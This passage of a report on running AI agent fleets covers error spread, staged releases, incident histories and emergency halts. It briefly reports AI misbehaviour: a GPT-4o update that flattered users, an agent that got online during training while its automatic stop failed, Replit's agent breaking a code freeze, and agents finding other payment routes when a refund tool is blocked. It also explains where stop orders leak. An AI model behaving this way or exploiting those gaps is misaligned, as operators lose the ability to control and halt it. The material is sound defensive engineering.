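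An earlier experiment appears to contradict this, but its hierarchy was different. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), faulty agents reduced a hierarchy's performance by only 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent for two other structures. In that hierarchy, one agent directed two others, which could correct mistakes because they also talked to each other. Zhou's hierarchy had only one worker. The name of a layout therefore matters less than whether an agent that receives an error can also get the correct information elsewhere.

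#### Checks

Missing or faulty checks are a common cause of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorted failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven frameworks into 14 types. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2 per cent of failures, incorrect checks 9.1 per cent, and tasks that stopped too early 6.2 per cent, according to the summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Failures between agents, such as not asking for clarification, made up about 32 per cent. Systems with a dedicated verifier failed less often, and checking the result against the overall goal improved performance by 15.6 per cent. The frameworks failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, but those rates come from older models and are probably too high for current ones.

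Huang and colleagues tested two checks. One let every agent challenge the others' outputs, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. The checks recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much a check can help when the original information is corrupt. Their check rejected bad evidence and fetched a fresh copy. In the sequential layout, this rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, but none when the replacement was corrupt too.

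### Which boundaries to cut

Shared memory is the most important channel to divide, because it can spread one agent's error to all the others. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how errors spread across six layouts and three models in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. When they put a factual error into one agent's input, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When they gave the same error to every agent that received the shared input, it fell by 16 to 27 points. In the first case, the other agents still had the correct input and could outvote or correct the one that didn't, a protection that is lost when a false note enters memory shared by the whole fleet.

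Memory can also help agents recover. Jia and colleagues found that MetaGPT kept over 90 per cent of its performance when an agent lost important information, because the others could look it up in a shared pool of messages. Camel, a two-agent system without such a pool, kept about 67 per cent. An operator could get much of this benefit by letting every cell read the original emails, contracts and task descriptions while keeping the agents' own conclusions inside the cell that produced them. In the returns example, the refund agents in other cells would then read the supplier's email instead of the faulty summary.

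The next priority is any agent that sends its output to many others. In two frameworks with a central manager, Xie and colleagues found that an error planted in the manager reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent. Giving each cell its own manager would limit the damage, and the manager's output is the best place for a resource-intensive check.

### A breaker between groups of agents

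A breaker on the link between two cells could count failed messages, but it would miss many errors. In Zhou's tests, 76 per cent of the failures caused by incomplete messages showed no sign when the message arrived, so the breaker has to examine the content of the messages.

Xie and colleagues built a layer that checks the messages agents send each other. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree and sends back claims that conflict. It checks the rest, or forwards them marked as uncertain. If an agent keeps resubmitting a conflicting claim, a circuit breaker drops it. The layer kept planted errors out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. Its weakness is that if a false claim passes the check, the layer judges later claims against it. A false claim could easily pass if the checking model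 shares the agents' flaw.

A record of claims also lets the breaker count how many instances in a cell have relied on the same unconfirmed note. If the breaker trips at ten instances, and each error causes 1.5 new ones, it will trip at about the fourth step, long before the error reaches 58 instances. Useful true notes will trip it too, so the response should be mild. The breaker keeps the note inside the cell until somebody has compared it with its source. If the note is false, the operator can use the record to find the instances that relied on it and review their work, which deleting the note alone would not correct.

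Finding where an error began is hard because the agent with the most obviously wrong output may only have repeated it. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it. When they chose the agent whose output had changed most, they were right 43 per cent of the time. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited from others raised this to 77 per cent. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also accounts for agents that correct an error they receive or abandon a correct answer. Its method analyses completed runs, so it would help more with cleaning up after an error than with stopping its spread.

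### What isolation costs

Isolation reduces performance most on tasks where agents gain a lot from working together, and that gain varies greatly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. For work like the planning tasks, an operator could get better results by separating the agents completely.

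Agents may also exchange the right pieces of information but fail to combine them into a correct answer. Meiklejohn describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which this happened often.

When agents exchange opinions to improve accuracy, cutting the links between them can make them much less accurate if their opinions are independent. In an example by Niu and colleagues, each opinion is right 65 per cent of the time, and an agent needs 16 others to reach 90 per cent by majority vote. If errors spread too easily at 16 links, no layout is both that accurate and safe. But copies of one model make such similar errors that the links would add very little accuracy and would still spread false claims.

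Dividing up the work is a better reason to keep agents linked, and in that case checking their work may be better than putting a boundary between them. Kim, Gu and colleagues also measured how much the agents' errors were amplified in the final result. Errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their answers before combining them, and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked them. Separating the agents stopped them from misleading each other, but their own mistakes still went unchecked into the final result.

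## Releasing models and instructions in stages

Cell boundaries give no protection against a bad model version or instruction if the operator sends it to every cell on the same day. In a *staged release*, the operator puts a change into one cell and waits to see what happens before giving it to the others.

### How a staged release works

AWS (2021) described its release method in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. After tests outside production, a new version goes to a single machine, which typically handles at most 10 per cent of the requests in its region or zone. If nothing goes wrong for at least an hour, the release system replaces the other machines, normally no more than a third at a time.

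The first wave covers a quiet region, so that few customers suffer if the change is bad. After at least 12 hours, the second wave goes to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Later waves cover several regions in parallel, with waits of two to four hours. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days. Releasing to one region at a time would be safer but could take weeks.

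Each wait also requires a minimum amount of work, such as 100 requests of a certain kind, because a lack of errors during a quiet night is weak evidence that the new version works. A program monitors errors and delays and automatically restores the old version if needed, often before an engineer responds. The first machine has its own alarms because it handles too little traffic to noticeably affect the averages for the whole service.

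An agent can do harm without causing errors or delays, so the operator also needs to compare results, such as reversed refunds, denied actions and complaints. The fairest comparison is with cells that run the old version during the same hours. Comparing with last week can mislead, because changes in how people use an agent can worsen its results without any new release. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Performance fell with each compaction in a session. In such a case, a side-by-side comparison would show both versions declining.

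### What waiting can reveal

If a flaw shows itself at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

P(seen) = 1 − e^(−rate × instances × hours)

Suppose a flaw appears on average once per 10,000 agent-hours. A first cell of 100 instances, watched for 24 hours, provides 2,400 agent-hours and has a 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21 per cent, chance of revealing the flaw. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires about 30,000 agent-hours, which would take the same cell 12.5 days. A full fleet of 10,000 instances would encounter the flaw about once an hour.

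Waves of increasing size shorten the wait. The table assumes 100 cells of 100 instances.

| Stage | Instances on the new version | Wait | Agent-hours so far | Chance that the flaw has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 100 | 24 hours | 2,400 | 21% |
| 5 cells | 500 | 24 hours | 14,400 | 76% |
| 25 cells | 2,500 | 12 hours | 44,400 | 99% |

The whole sequence takes two and a half days and leaves three-quarters of the fleet on the old version until the end.

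These figures assume that somebody recognises the flaw the first time it appears. More often, the flaw only makes the new version do something more frequently than the old one. If agents normally have one denied action per 100 agent-hours, a cell of 100 agents has about 24 denied actions a day. A version that doubled this to 48 would stand out. A rise of 20 per cent, to 29, would look like chance, and detecting it reliably would take about 18 days with 100 instances on each version.

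A small first stage helps most against flaws that make many instances fail at once. Suppose the operator needs six hours to notice the first failure and roll back the release. With the random flaw above, the first cell would have about one failure and the full fleet about seven, a difference of only six. If a common trigger makes every instance fail at once, the first cell has 100 failures and the full fleet 10,000.

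Waiting between stages doesn't reveal a flaw until something triggers it. For example, a trial that ends in November won't show that a model mishandles year-end invoices. Google's quota check and Microsoft's gateway fix had both reached every region before anything triggered their flaws. An operator can trigger some flaws deliberately, for instance by replaying last December's invoices, but this only finds flaws that appear in past work or in cases someone thought to test.

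### Staging everything that changes an agent

AWS uses the same safeguards for settings and operating-system patches as for code, because a bad setting can do as much damage as bad code. Agents need these safeguards for more kinds of changes, including changes to models and instructions.

| Change | How to stage it | What makes going back difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Request the new version in one cell and the old one elsewhere | The provider must still offer the old version |
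| System instructions | Number each text and choose the version by cell | Sessions under way may keep the new text |
| Tool descriptions | Serve approved copies through a gateway | The tool may have changed too, so the old description may now be wrong |
| Filters | Run the new filter beside the old one without letting it block anything | Once the new filter is in charge, harmful actions it allows may be permanent |
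| Memory | Release new notes to one cell at a time | Finished work may already rely on a false note |

Filters are the easiest to test safely. The old and new versions judge the same real actions, but only the old version's decisions take effect, and people review the cases where their decisions differ. A new model is harder to test this way. An operator can give it recorded tasks, but once it acts differently from the old model, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

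Rolling back to an old version does not undo what the new one did, such as paying refunds or sending emails, so it makes sense to give the first cell lower limits on irreversible actions. The two versions must also work with each other's data, and AWS tests for this before each release. If a new model writes 4 May as 04/05 and the old one reads that as 5 April, rolling back could create a second set of errors.

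A stage also fails to contain a change that affects something outside that stage. In one incident at OpenAI, the release of an internal service began by accidentally removing a resource that existing instances needed to route requests. Successful conversation requests fell by about 35 per cent at the worst point, although services outside the affected clusters worked normally. In another incident, according to OpenAI, a configuration rollout made one service connect repeatedly to a shared system. These connections used up shared capacity and disrupted the API (which other companies' programs use to access the models), Codex and ChatGPT at the same time.

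Rolling back to an old version can fail too. On 25 July 2026, a new configuration at OpenAI didn't match the version of a service already running, and some users could not log in. Engineers restored the old configuration after 51 minutes. A bug then prevented them from properly blocking the bad one, so an automated release installed it again about an hour and a half later and caused another 34 minutes of errors. OpenAI (2026) promised better blocks and longer monitoring before a change reaches all users. Operators should test both the rollback and the block that keeps the bad version from being reinstalled.

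### Faults that passed the tests

That fault caused obvious errors, but faults that only make a model's answers worse have lasted much longer. The table lists seven, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers the three from August 2025, and the three from 2026 are the Claude Code changes described earlier.

| Start | Fault | Who or what it affected | Time until reversed |
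|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | GPT-4o update that flattered users | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 5 days |
| 5 August 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, later up to 16% | 30 days for the main fix |
| 25 August 2025 | Wrong characters and broken code in answers | Some requests to three Claude models | Up to 8 days |
| 25 August 2025 | Change that exposed a bug in the chip software | Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to other models | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
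| 4 March 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Claude Code users of two models who kept the default | 34 days |
| 26 March 2026 | Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | Sessions on two models that had been idle for an hour | 15 days |
| 16 April 2026 | Limits on the length of answers | Claude Code on three models | 4 days |

Most of these changes went through extensive tests, and several went through a small first stage.

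#### Measuring the wrong thing

OpenAI gave its GPT-4o update to a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. But the update flattered users, and their approval was a poor way to detect that. Other tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

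A longer trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the reward that had limited flattery. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

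#### Averages that hide a small group

A routing fault at Anthropic began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users complained early in the month, but their reports looked like normal variation, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August.

Such a fault is hard to detect from the overall failure rate. Suppose 10 per cent of tasks normally fail, but 40 per cent fail on the wrong servers. If the fault affects 0.8 per cent of tasks, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.24 percentage points, and detecting that rise reliably would take about 250,000 tasks from before the fault and as many after it. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take a few dozen tasks from each. An operator should therefore break results down by server type, tool and cell, as well as looking at the average.

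On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The fault peaked two days later, when it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. A change that causes little harm in its first stage can therefore become much more harmful when something else changes.

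The other two faults began in the last week of August, which made the pattern of complaints more confusing. One came from a bug in the software that prepares Claude for Google's chips. Under certain conditions, it removed the most likely next word from consideration, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause.

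Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, but its tests missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

#### A test version that differs from the real one

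The 2026 bug that discarded Claude's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An idle hour triggered the bug, and few tests would include one. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get.

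It later had an automated reviewer check the faulty code again, with enough surrounding code to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is only one bug, but it is a reason to repeat old reviews whenever a better model becomes available.

The lower reasoning setting was more of a misjudgement than a missed fault. Anthropic's tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter delays, and the company thought users would accept the trade-off, but many didn't. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD, a chip company, called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

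In both years, users noticed a decline before Anthropic could explain it. Complaints are a useful warning and are easier to interpret if a fleet operator changes one thing at a time and records the versions used for each task. A cluster of complaints from the first cell to receive a change then points to that change as the cause. Anthropic has promised trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable.

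### Keeping some cells different

A staged release ends with every cell on the same version. An operator could instead keep some cells on another model, or one version behind.

Keeping some cells on the older version protects against flaws that an update introduces but that only appear later. If a fifth of the fleet stays one version behind, those cells can keep working when the new version fails, and the operator already knows that the older version works under real load. This does not protect against a flaw that both versions contain. A model from another company may avoid such a flaw, but different models still fail many of the same difficult tasks.

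An option that takes less work is to run the same model on different platforms. Anthropic offers Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Two of the three faults of August 2025 affected only Anthropic's own service. The other, the routing fault, affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's. An operator with cells on two platforms would probably have kept some of them working properly without testing a second model. The weights would still be the same everywhere, so this helps only with faults in how a provider runs the model.

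Different providers may also depend on the same infrastructure. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), an anonymous blog post, points out that rival AI services rely on a small number of cloud and network companies, and that customers cannot easily find out which ones the services share. It does not attribute the overlapping outages of 3 September to any particular company. That day, Claude Sonnet kept working while Claude Opus returned errors, so a second model from the same provider would have helped.

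#### The cost of variety

An operator has to test each change on every model in use, so five changes a week across three models require 15 rounds of tests instead of five. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately, after the same length limits made several models worse.

Customers also get uneven service. Suppose four-fifths of the cells run a model that completes 95 per cent of tasks, and the rest run one that completes 90 per cent. The average completion rate falls by only one percentage point, but customers in the cells with the weaker model see twice as many failures. The operator could give the weaker model only easy tasks, but then the operator would not know whether it could take over the difficult ones in an emergency.

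#### Pinned and retired versions

Requesting a fixed version of a model, known as *pinning*, protects against unannounced changes to the weights, but the provider can still change the software that runs them. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a model's weights without changing the version number. But an upgrade to the software behind Opus 4.1 degraded some of its answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

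By contrast, the three Claude Code faults of 2026 did not affect the API. An operator with its own agent software and instructions would have avoided all of them, but one that had built agents with Anthropic's development kit, the Claude Agent SDK, would not have. An operator therefore has to control when the agent software changes, as well as pin the model.

When a provider retires a version, every cell pinned to it has to move by the same date. An operator who waits until the last day has to change the whole fleet at once, with no old version to go back to. The two-and-a-half-day schedule above is too short if the agents do important work at the end of each month, so the first cell should probably move at least a month before the deadline. If some cells kept the retired version as a reserve, the operator also needs a new reserve. An operator can avoid the deadline by keeping a copy of a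 model with openly available weights, but then has to run and maintain it.

### When a fix can't wait

Releasing in stages assumes that the old version is safe to keep running. If attackers know about a flaw in it, a slow release leaves most of the fleet exposed, but a fast one may break all of it at once.

The US National Security Agency had trouble with urgent security patches in November 2026. The month before, researchers had found vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites and internal systems use. On 17 November, NSANet, the agency's internal network for classified information, began to fail. NSA (2026) attributed the problem to "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more specific, saying the PHP patches had "caused some of these systems to not come back up".

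The NSA's network disruption lasted three days (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). A source said that logging in strained the network more than anything else, so the agency staggered its employees' arrival times. The source also said that classified national security work continued (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The agency gave no details of the disruption's scope (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*), so it is unclear whether the agency first tried the patches on a small part of the network.

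It is unclear how many other outages had this cause. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) listed nine prominent incidents from that week and found explicit reports of vulnerability patching only for the NSA's. JPMorgan Chase, for example, blamed a software bug in hardware systems on its own premises. But a few days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent glitches at banks to real-time security patching, according to Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. The pressure to patch quickly is likely to grow because AI is finding serious flaws faster, and in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to update old systems.

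Operators can resolve much of the conflict by keeping the first stage and shortening the waits. If a patch stops machines from restarting, operators can see the fault within minutes. Suppose a network has 20 groups of machines, and its operator patches one group and waits an hour before patching the rest. A fault like the NSA's would disable one group instead of 20, and the other 19 would stay exposed to attack for only an hour longer. AWS normally waits days between stages to find slower and rarer faults. Risking those faults may be worthwhile when an attack is likely.

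AWS handles urgent changes in a similar way, putting them through every usual step but with shorter waits. Its most experienced engineers review both the change and its urgency, the team keeps the change as small as possible, and people watch the release instead of leaving that to alarms. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists using manual emergency procedures to skip steps as a common mistake.

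The fast route works only if few changes use it, because nobody can give that much attention to dozens of patches a week. In 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, changed its patching rules for federal agencies to concentrate on the flaws that directly affect government networks. The agency calls this "patch smarter, not harder", according to Risky Bulletin's *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules*.

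Operators of agents can also apply a quick partial fix while they prepare a complete one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o when it changed the instructions before restoring the old weights. If an operator learns that a certain kind of email can make its agents send out customer data, it could immediately block outgoing attachments in every cell, then release a corrected model in stages. The block would interrupt some legitimate work, but the operator can predict which tasks will stop and can lift the block in seconds. A new model released to the whole fleet overnight might fail in ways nobody had thought to test.

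## Stopping a whole fleet of agents

If a flaw is already doing damage in every cell, the operator may have to stop all the agents at once. People or programs have to detect the fault, decide to stop the agents, send the order, enforce it, sort out the half-finished work and restart them.

The table shows a hypothetical halt at an online shop with 1,000 agent instances, each taking 2 actions a minute. At 10:00, a shared flaw starts making every action harmful.

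| Step | Time taken | Finished at | Harmful actions during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 8 minutes | 10:08 | 16,000 |
| Decide to stop | 30 minutes | 10:38 | 60,000 |
| Send and enforce the order | 35 seconds | 10:38:35 | About 1,200 |
| Sort out half-finished work | 2 hours | About 12:40 | None |
| Restart in stages | 3 hours | About 15:40 | Few, if the flaw is gone |

Most of the harm happens while people are deciding. Deciding in five minutes instead of 30 would prevent 50,000 harmful actions, while instant enforcement would prevent only about 1,200. The last two steps take longest, but the agents have stopped doing damage by then.

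### Deciding to stop

The 30 minutes in the table come from a rule in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts about a model, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe problems to shut a run down with no human involved. Its training jobs already stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

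Automatic stops can fail too. In September 2026, an OpenAI monitor raised an alarm within minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). Knowing the cause doesn't guarantee a quick stop either. Google's engineers understood their June 2025 outage within ten minutes but needed 40 minutes to apply the bypass everywhere.

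Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost heavily because it was slow to stop its automated order router. On 1 August 2012, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

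Knight's staff had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still had an old, unused function, which the new orders accidentally activated. Knight's system had sent automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, and the SEC notes that Knight had not designed them as alerts. Knight kept sending orders while its engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then failed the same way as the eighth.

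Knight removed the new code, which was reasonable given its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong. It could have cut the router off from the market without diagnosing the fault. An automatic limit could have done this, but Knight's risk controls were not linked to its order entry, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains.

A simple comparison shows when to stop before knowing the cause. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm per minute if it is, *w* the minutes needed to investigate and *C* the cost of an unnecessary halt. Halting first is cheaper if:

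*p* × *H* × *w* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose a real fault costs the shop £2,000 a minute, an investigation takes 30 minutes and an unnecessary halt costs £5,000. The shop should then halt before investigating whenever the alarm has more than a 7.7 per cent chance of being real. If suspending only refunds cost £500 and stopped the harm just as well, the threshold would fall to 0.8 per cent. Most alarms from a typical monitor are false, so an operator can justify a cheap, limited stop far more often than a full halt.

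US lawmakers disagree about who should be able to stop the most powerful models. According to Stan, a bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while another would leave that decision to the companies. When a shop's agents have an ordinary fault, the shop's own staff will almost always know first.

### Enforcing the order from outside

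An operator could message every agent to stop, but an agent might misread the message or not see it until its current tool call ends. The code freeze that Replit's agent broke was this kind of instruction. A stop order is more dependable if systems outside the agent enforce it.

| Where to enforce | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The agent's choice of further actions | A script or tool call already running |
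| Credentials | Requests to systems that check whether a credential is still valid | Requests to systems that accept it until it expires |
| Tool gateway | Calls that go through the gateway | Direct connections that bypass it |
| Network | All traffic to and from the agent | Work that outside systems have already accepted |

Cutting off model access is a good first step, because every instance needs the model to choose its next action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. *Control Room* explains that the system tracks the models used in OpenAI's research, including training, evaluation and data processing.

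A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), describes the steps. A monitor sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. Its services for customers use separate emergency controls.

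Few operators of agents seem to publish comparable figures. OpenAI's figure also covers only the model's output, and a tool can keep working after the model has stopped. Suppose an agent starts a script that emails 50,000 customers at 100 a second. If the operator cuts off the model a minute later, the script will still send the remaining 44,000 emails. OpenAI similarly warns customers in its guide to *misalignment monitoring* that a successful block on a request doesn't confirm that execution has stopped or that earlier actions have been reversed, so they have to check their own task and tool records.

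Withdrawing credentials can be slow as well. Many systems accept a token until it expires, without checking whether anybody has cancelled it. If tokens last 15 minutes and the operator uses no other control, 1,000 instances could take another 30,000 actions after the operator stops issuing new tokens. Blocking calls at a tool gateway is faster, but only works if the agents have no other way to reach the tools. Cutting the network stops the most activity, but it can also cut off cleanup programs, so those need a separate connection.

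Hemingway built a small demonstration of a stop flag that an agent checks before each step but cannot change. The check is part of the agent's loop, so a stop would take effect only after the current tool call had finished. The first version also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, although Hemingway recommends that agents stop when their controls fail.

Spare copies can make a system harder to stop. Bloomberg, which Stan cites, reports that large models have no single point of failure because they run in data centres around the world, some of which the AI company may not control. An operator of agents can stop them more easily because it can block its own accounts. But if it runs cells on two providers' models so that some cells keep working in an outage, its stop order has to work with both providers.

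### A kill switch that caused an outage

A system that can stop every agent can also stop them all by mistake. If Control Room fails, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This prevents a fault or an attacker from disabling the halt, but it makes all those jobs depend on Control Room. In a commercial fleet with the same rule, a halt system that was down 0.1 per cent of the time would stop work for about nine hours a year.

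An operator could reduce this drawback by giving each instance a permission that lasts 60 seconds and renewing it every 20. The agents would keep working through any failure of up to 40 seconds, but a halt could take as long as 60 seconds. Longer permissions would let the agents work through longer failures but make halts slower.

Cloudflare caused an outage on 5 December 2025 by using a kill switch (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. They gradually released a change that let the firewall examine up to 1 MB of each request instead of 128 KB. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, which took effect across the whole network within seconds.

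Engineers had used the kill switch several times before and followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but a bug that had been there for years made other code fail when it tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist.

The failure affected customers on Cloudflare's older proxy who used its standard firewall rules, and they accounted for about 28 per cent of the network's web traffic. The newer proxy did not have the bug. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later, at 09:11. Traffic was back to normal at 09:12, 25 minutes after the change went out.

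Seventeen days earlier, after its previous large outage, Cloudflare had listed more global kill switches among its planned improvements. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the incident as an example of a system meant to improve reliability reducing it instead. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts more weight on the global configuration changes behind both outages. The second explanation is probably more useful to operators, because they can't test every use of a kill switch but can avoid applying it to every server at once.

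The testing tool had no effect on customers, so Cloudflare could have turned it off gradually. Even an urgent halt can begin with one cell. If the operator of the 1,000 agents stops one cell and waits ten seconds before stopping the other nine, those nine take about 300 more actions. Allowing those actions is better than sending a faulty halt command to every cell, provided that a program can check the first cell in that time. Regular practice would also help, and it should cover every kind of action the switch can disable.

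### Choosing what to stop

The best scope for a halt depends on what the operator knows.

| What to stop | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | The trigger seems to be local | Other cells continue even if they have met the same trigger |
| One model version | The failures began with a new version | The old version may have the flaw too |
| One kind of action | The harm is clear but its cause is not | Agents may get the same result in another way |
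| Everything | Neither the harm nor its cause is clear | All useful work stops |

Stopping one kind of action is often the best first response to a shared flaw. If agents in several cells are issuing wrong refunds, the operator can suspend refunds everywhere without knowing whether the model, the instructions or a tool description is at fault. The agents can still look up orders and answer questions. The block has to cover every way of giving customers money, including store credit and the payment company's website, because an agent that can't use its refund tool may try another method.

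Stopping a model version works only if other cells run a different version, and those cells may lack the capacity to take over. Suppose 800 instances run the new version and 200 run the old one. If the operator stops the 800 and sends all their tasks to the 200, each of the 200 will receive five times its normal work. Leaving most of the halted tasks waiting is safer.

A full halt should leave monitors and cleanup programs running. If an agent does some of this work, such as checking payments for fraud, a person or a simpler program has to be ready to take over.

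### Half-finished work

Suppose an agent handles a return in four steps. It marks the order as returned, refunds £20, books a courier to collect the goods and emails the customer. A halt after the second step leaves the customer with both the money and the goods. If a new instance restarts the task from the beginning, it may pay a second refund.

*Repeatable (idempotent) actions* prevent the second payment because doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Each refund request carries a fixed label, such as "refund for return 8817". The payment service records the labels it has processed and ignores any repeats. The label has to come from the task, because if a new instance made up its own label, the service would pay the refund again.

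If the shop abandons the task, it needs *compensating actions*, which reverse the effects of completed steps. It can cancel the courier and mark the order as sold again, but it may have trouble getting the refund back, and it can't unsend an email. So agents should leave the steps hardest to reverse until last where possible.

Ordinary code should do most of this cleanup, since a restarted agent may still have the flaw. For the code to work, the system has to log each action before it starts and again when it ends. If each instance performs two one-second actions a minute, about 33 of the 1,000 instances will be in the middle of one when the halt takes effect. The log will show that these actions started but not whether they worked, so the code has to query the payment or courier service. Doing the cleanup by hand, at five minutes for each of the 1,000 unfinished tasks, would take 83 hours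 of work.

Letting each agent finish its current action is usually a better compromise than letting it finish its whole task. Finishing the tasks would leave fewer of them half-done, but if each task has 20 actions, the average agent has about ten left, so a fleet of 1,000 agents would take about 10,000 more harmful actions.

Some work isn't safe to leave half-finished. An agent that has taken a server out of service may need to put it back, and one that is moving a customer's data may need to make the old copy authoritative again. When Knight stopped its orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its losses came from closing these positions.

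### Restarting the agents

Before restarting, the operator has to remove the flaw or block its trigger, and delete any false notes the agents saved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A shop doesn't need anything so elaborate, but it would help to write down what went wrong, how the operator knows the repair works, and what result would make them stop the agents again. Someone who isn't under pressure to clear the backlog should approve the restart.

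Permissions can return in stages. Agents in the first cell might at first only read data and propose actions, then make changes that are easy to reverse, and finally issue payments. Adding cells gradually also avoids the kind of overload that delayed Google's recovery in us-central1.

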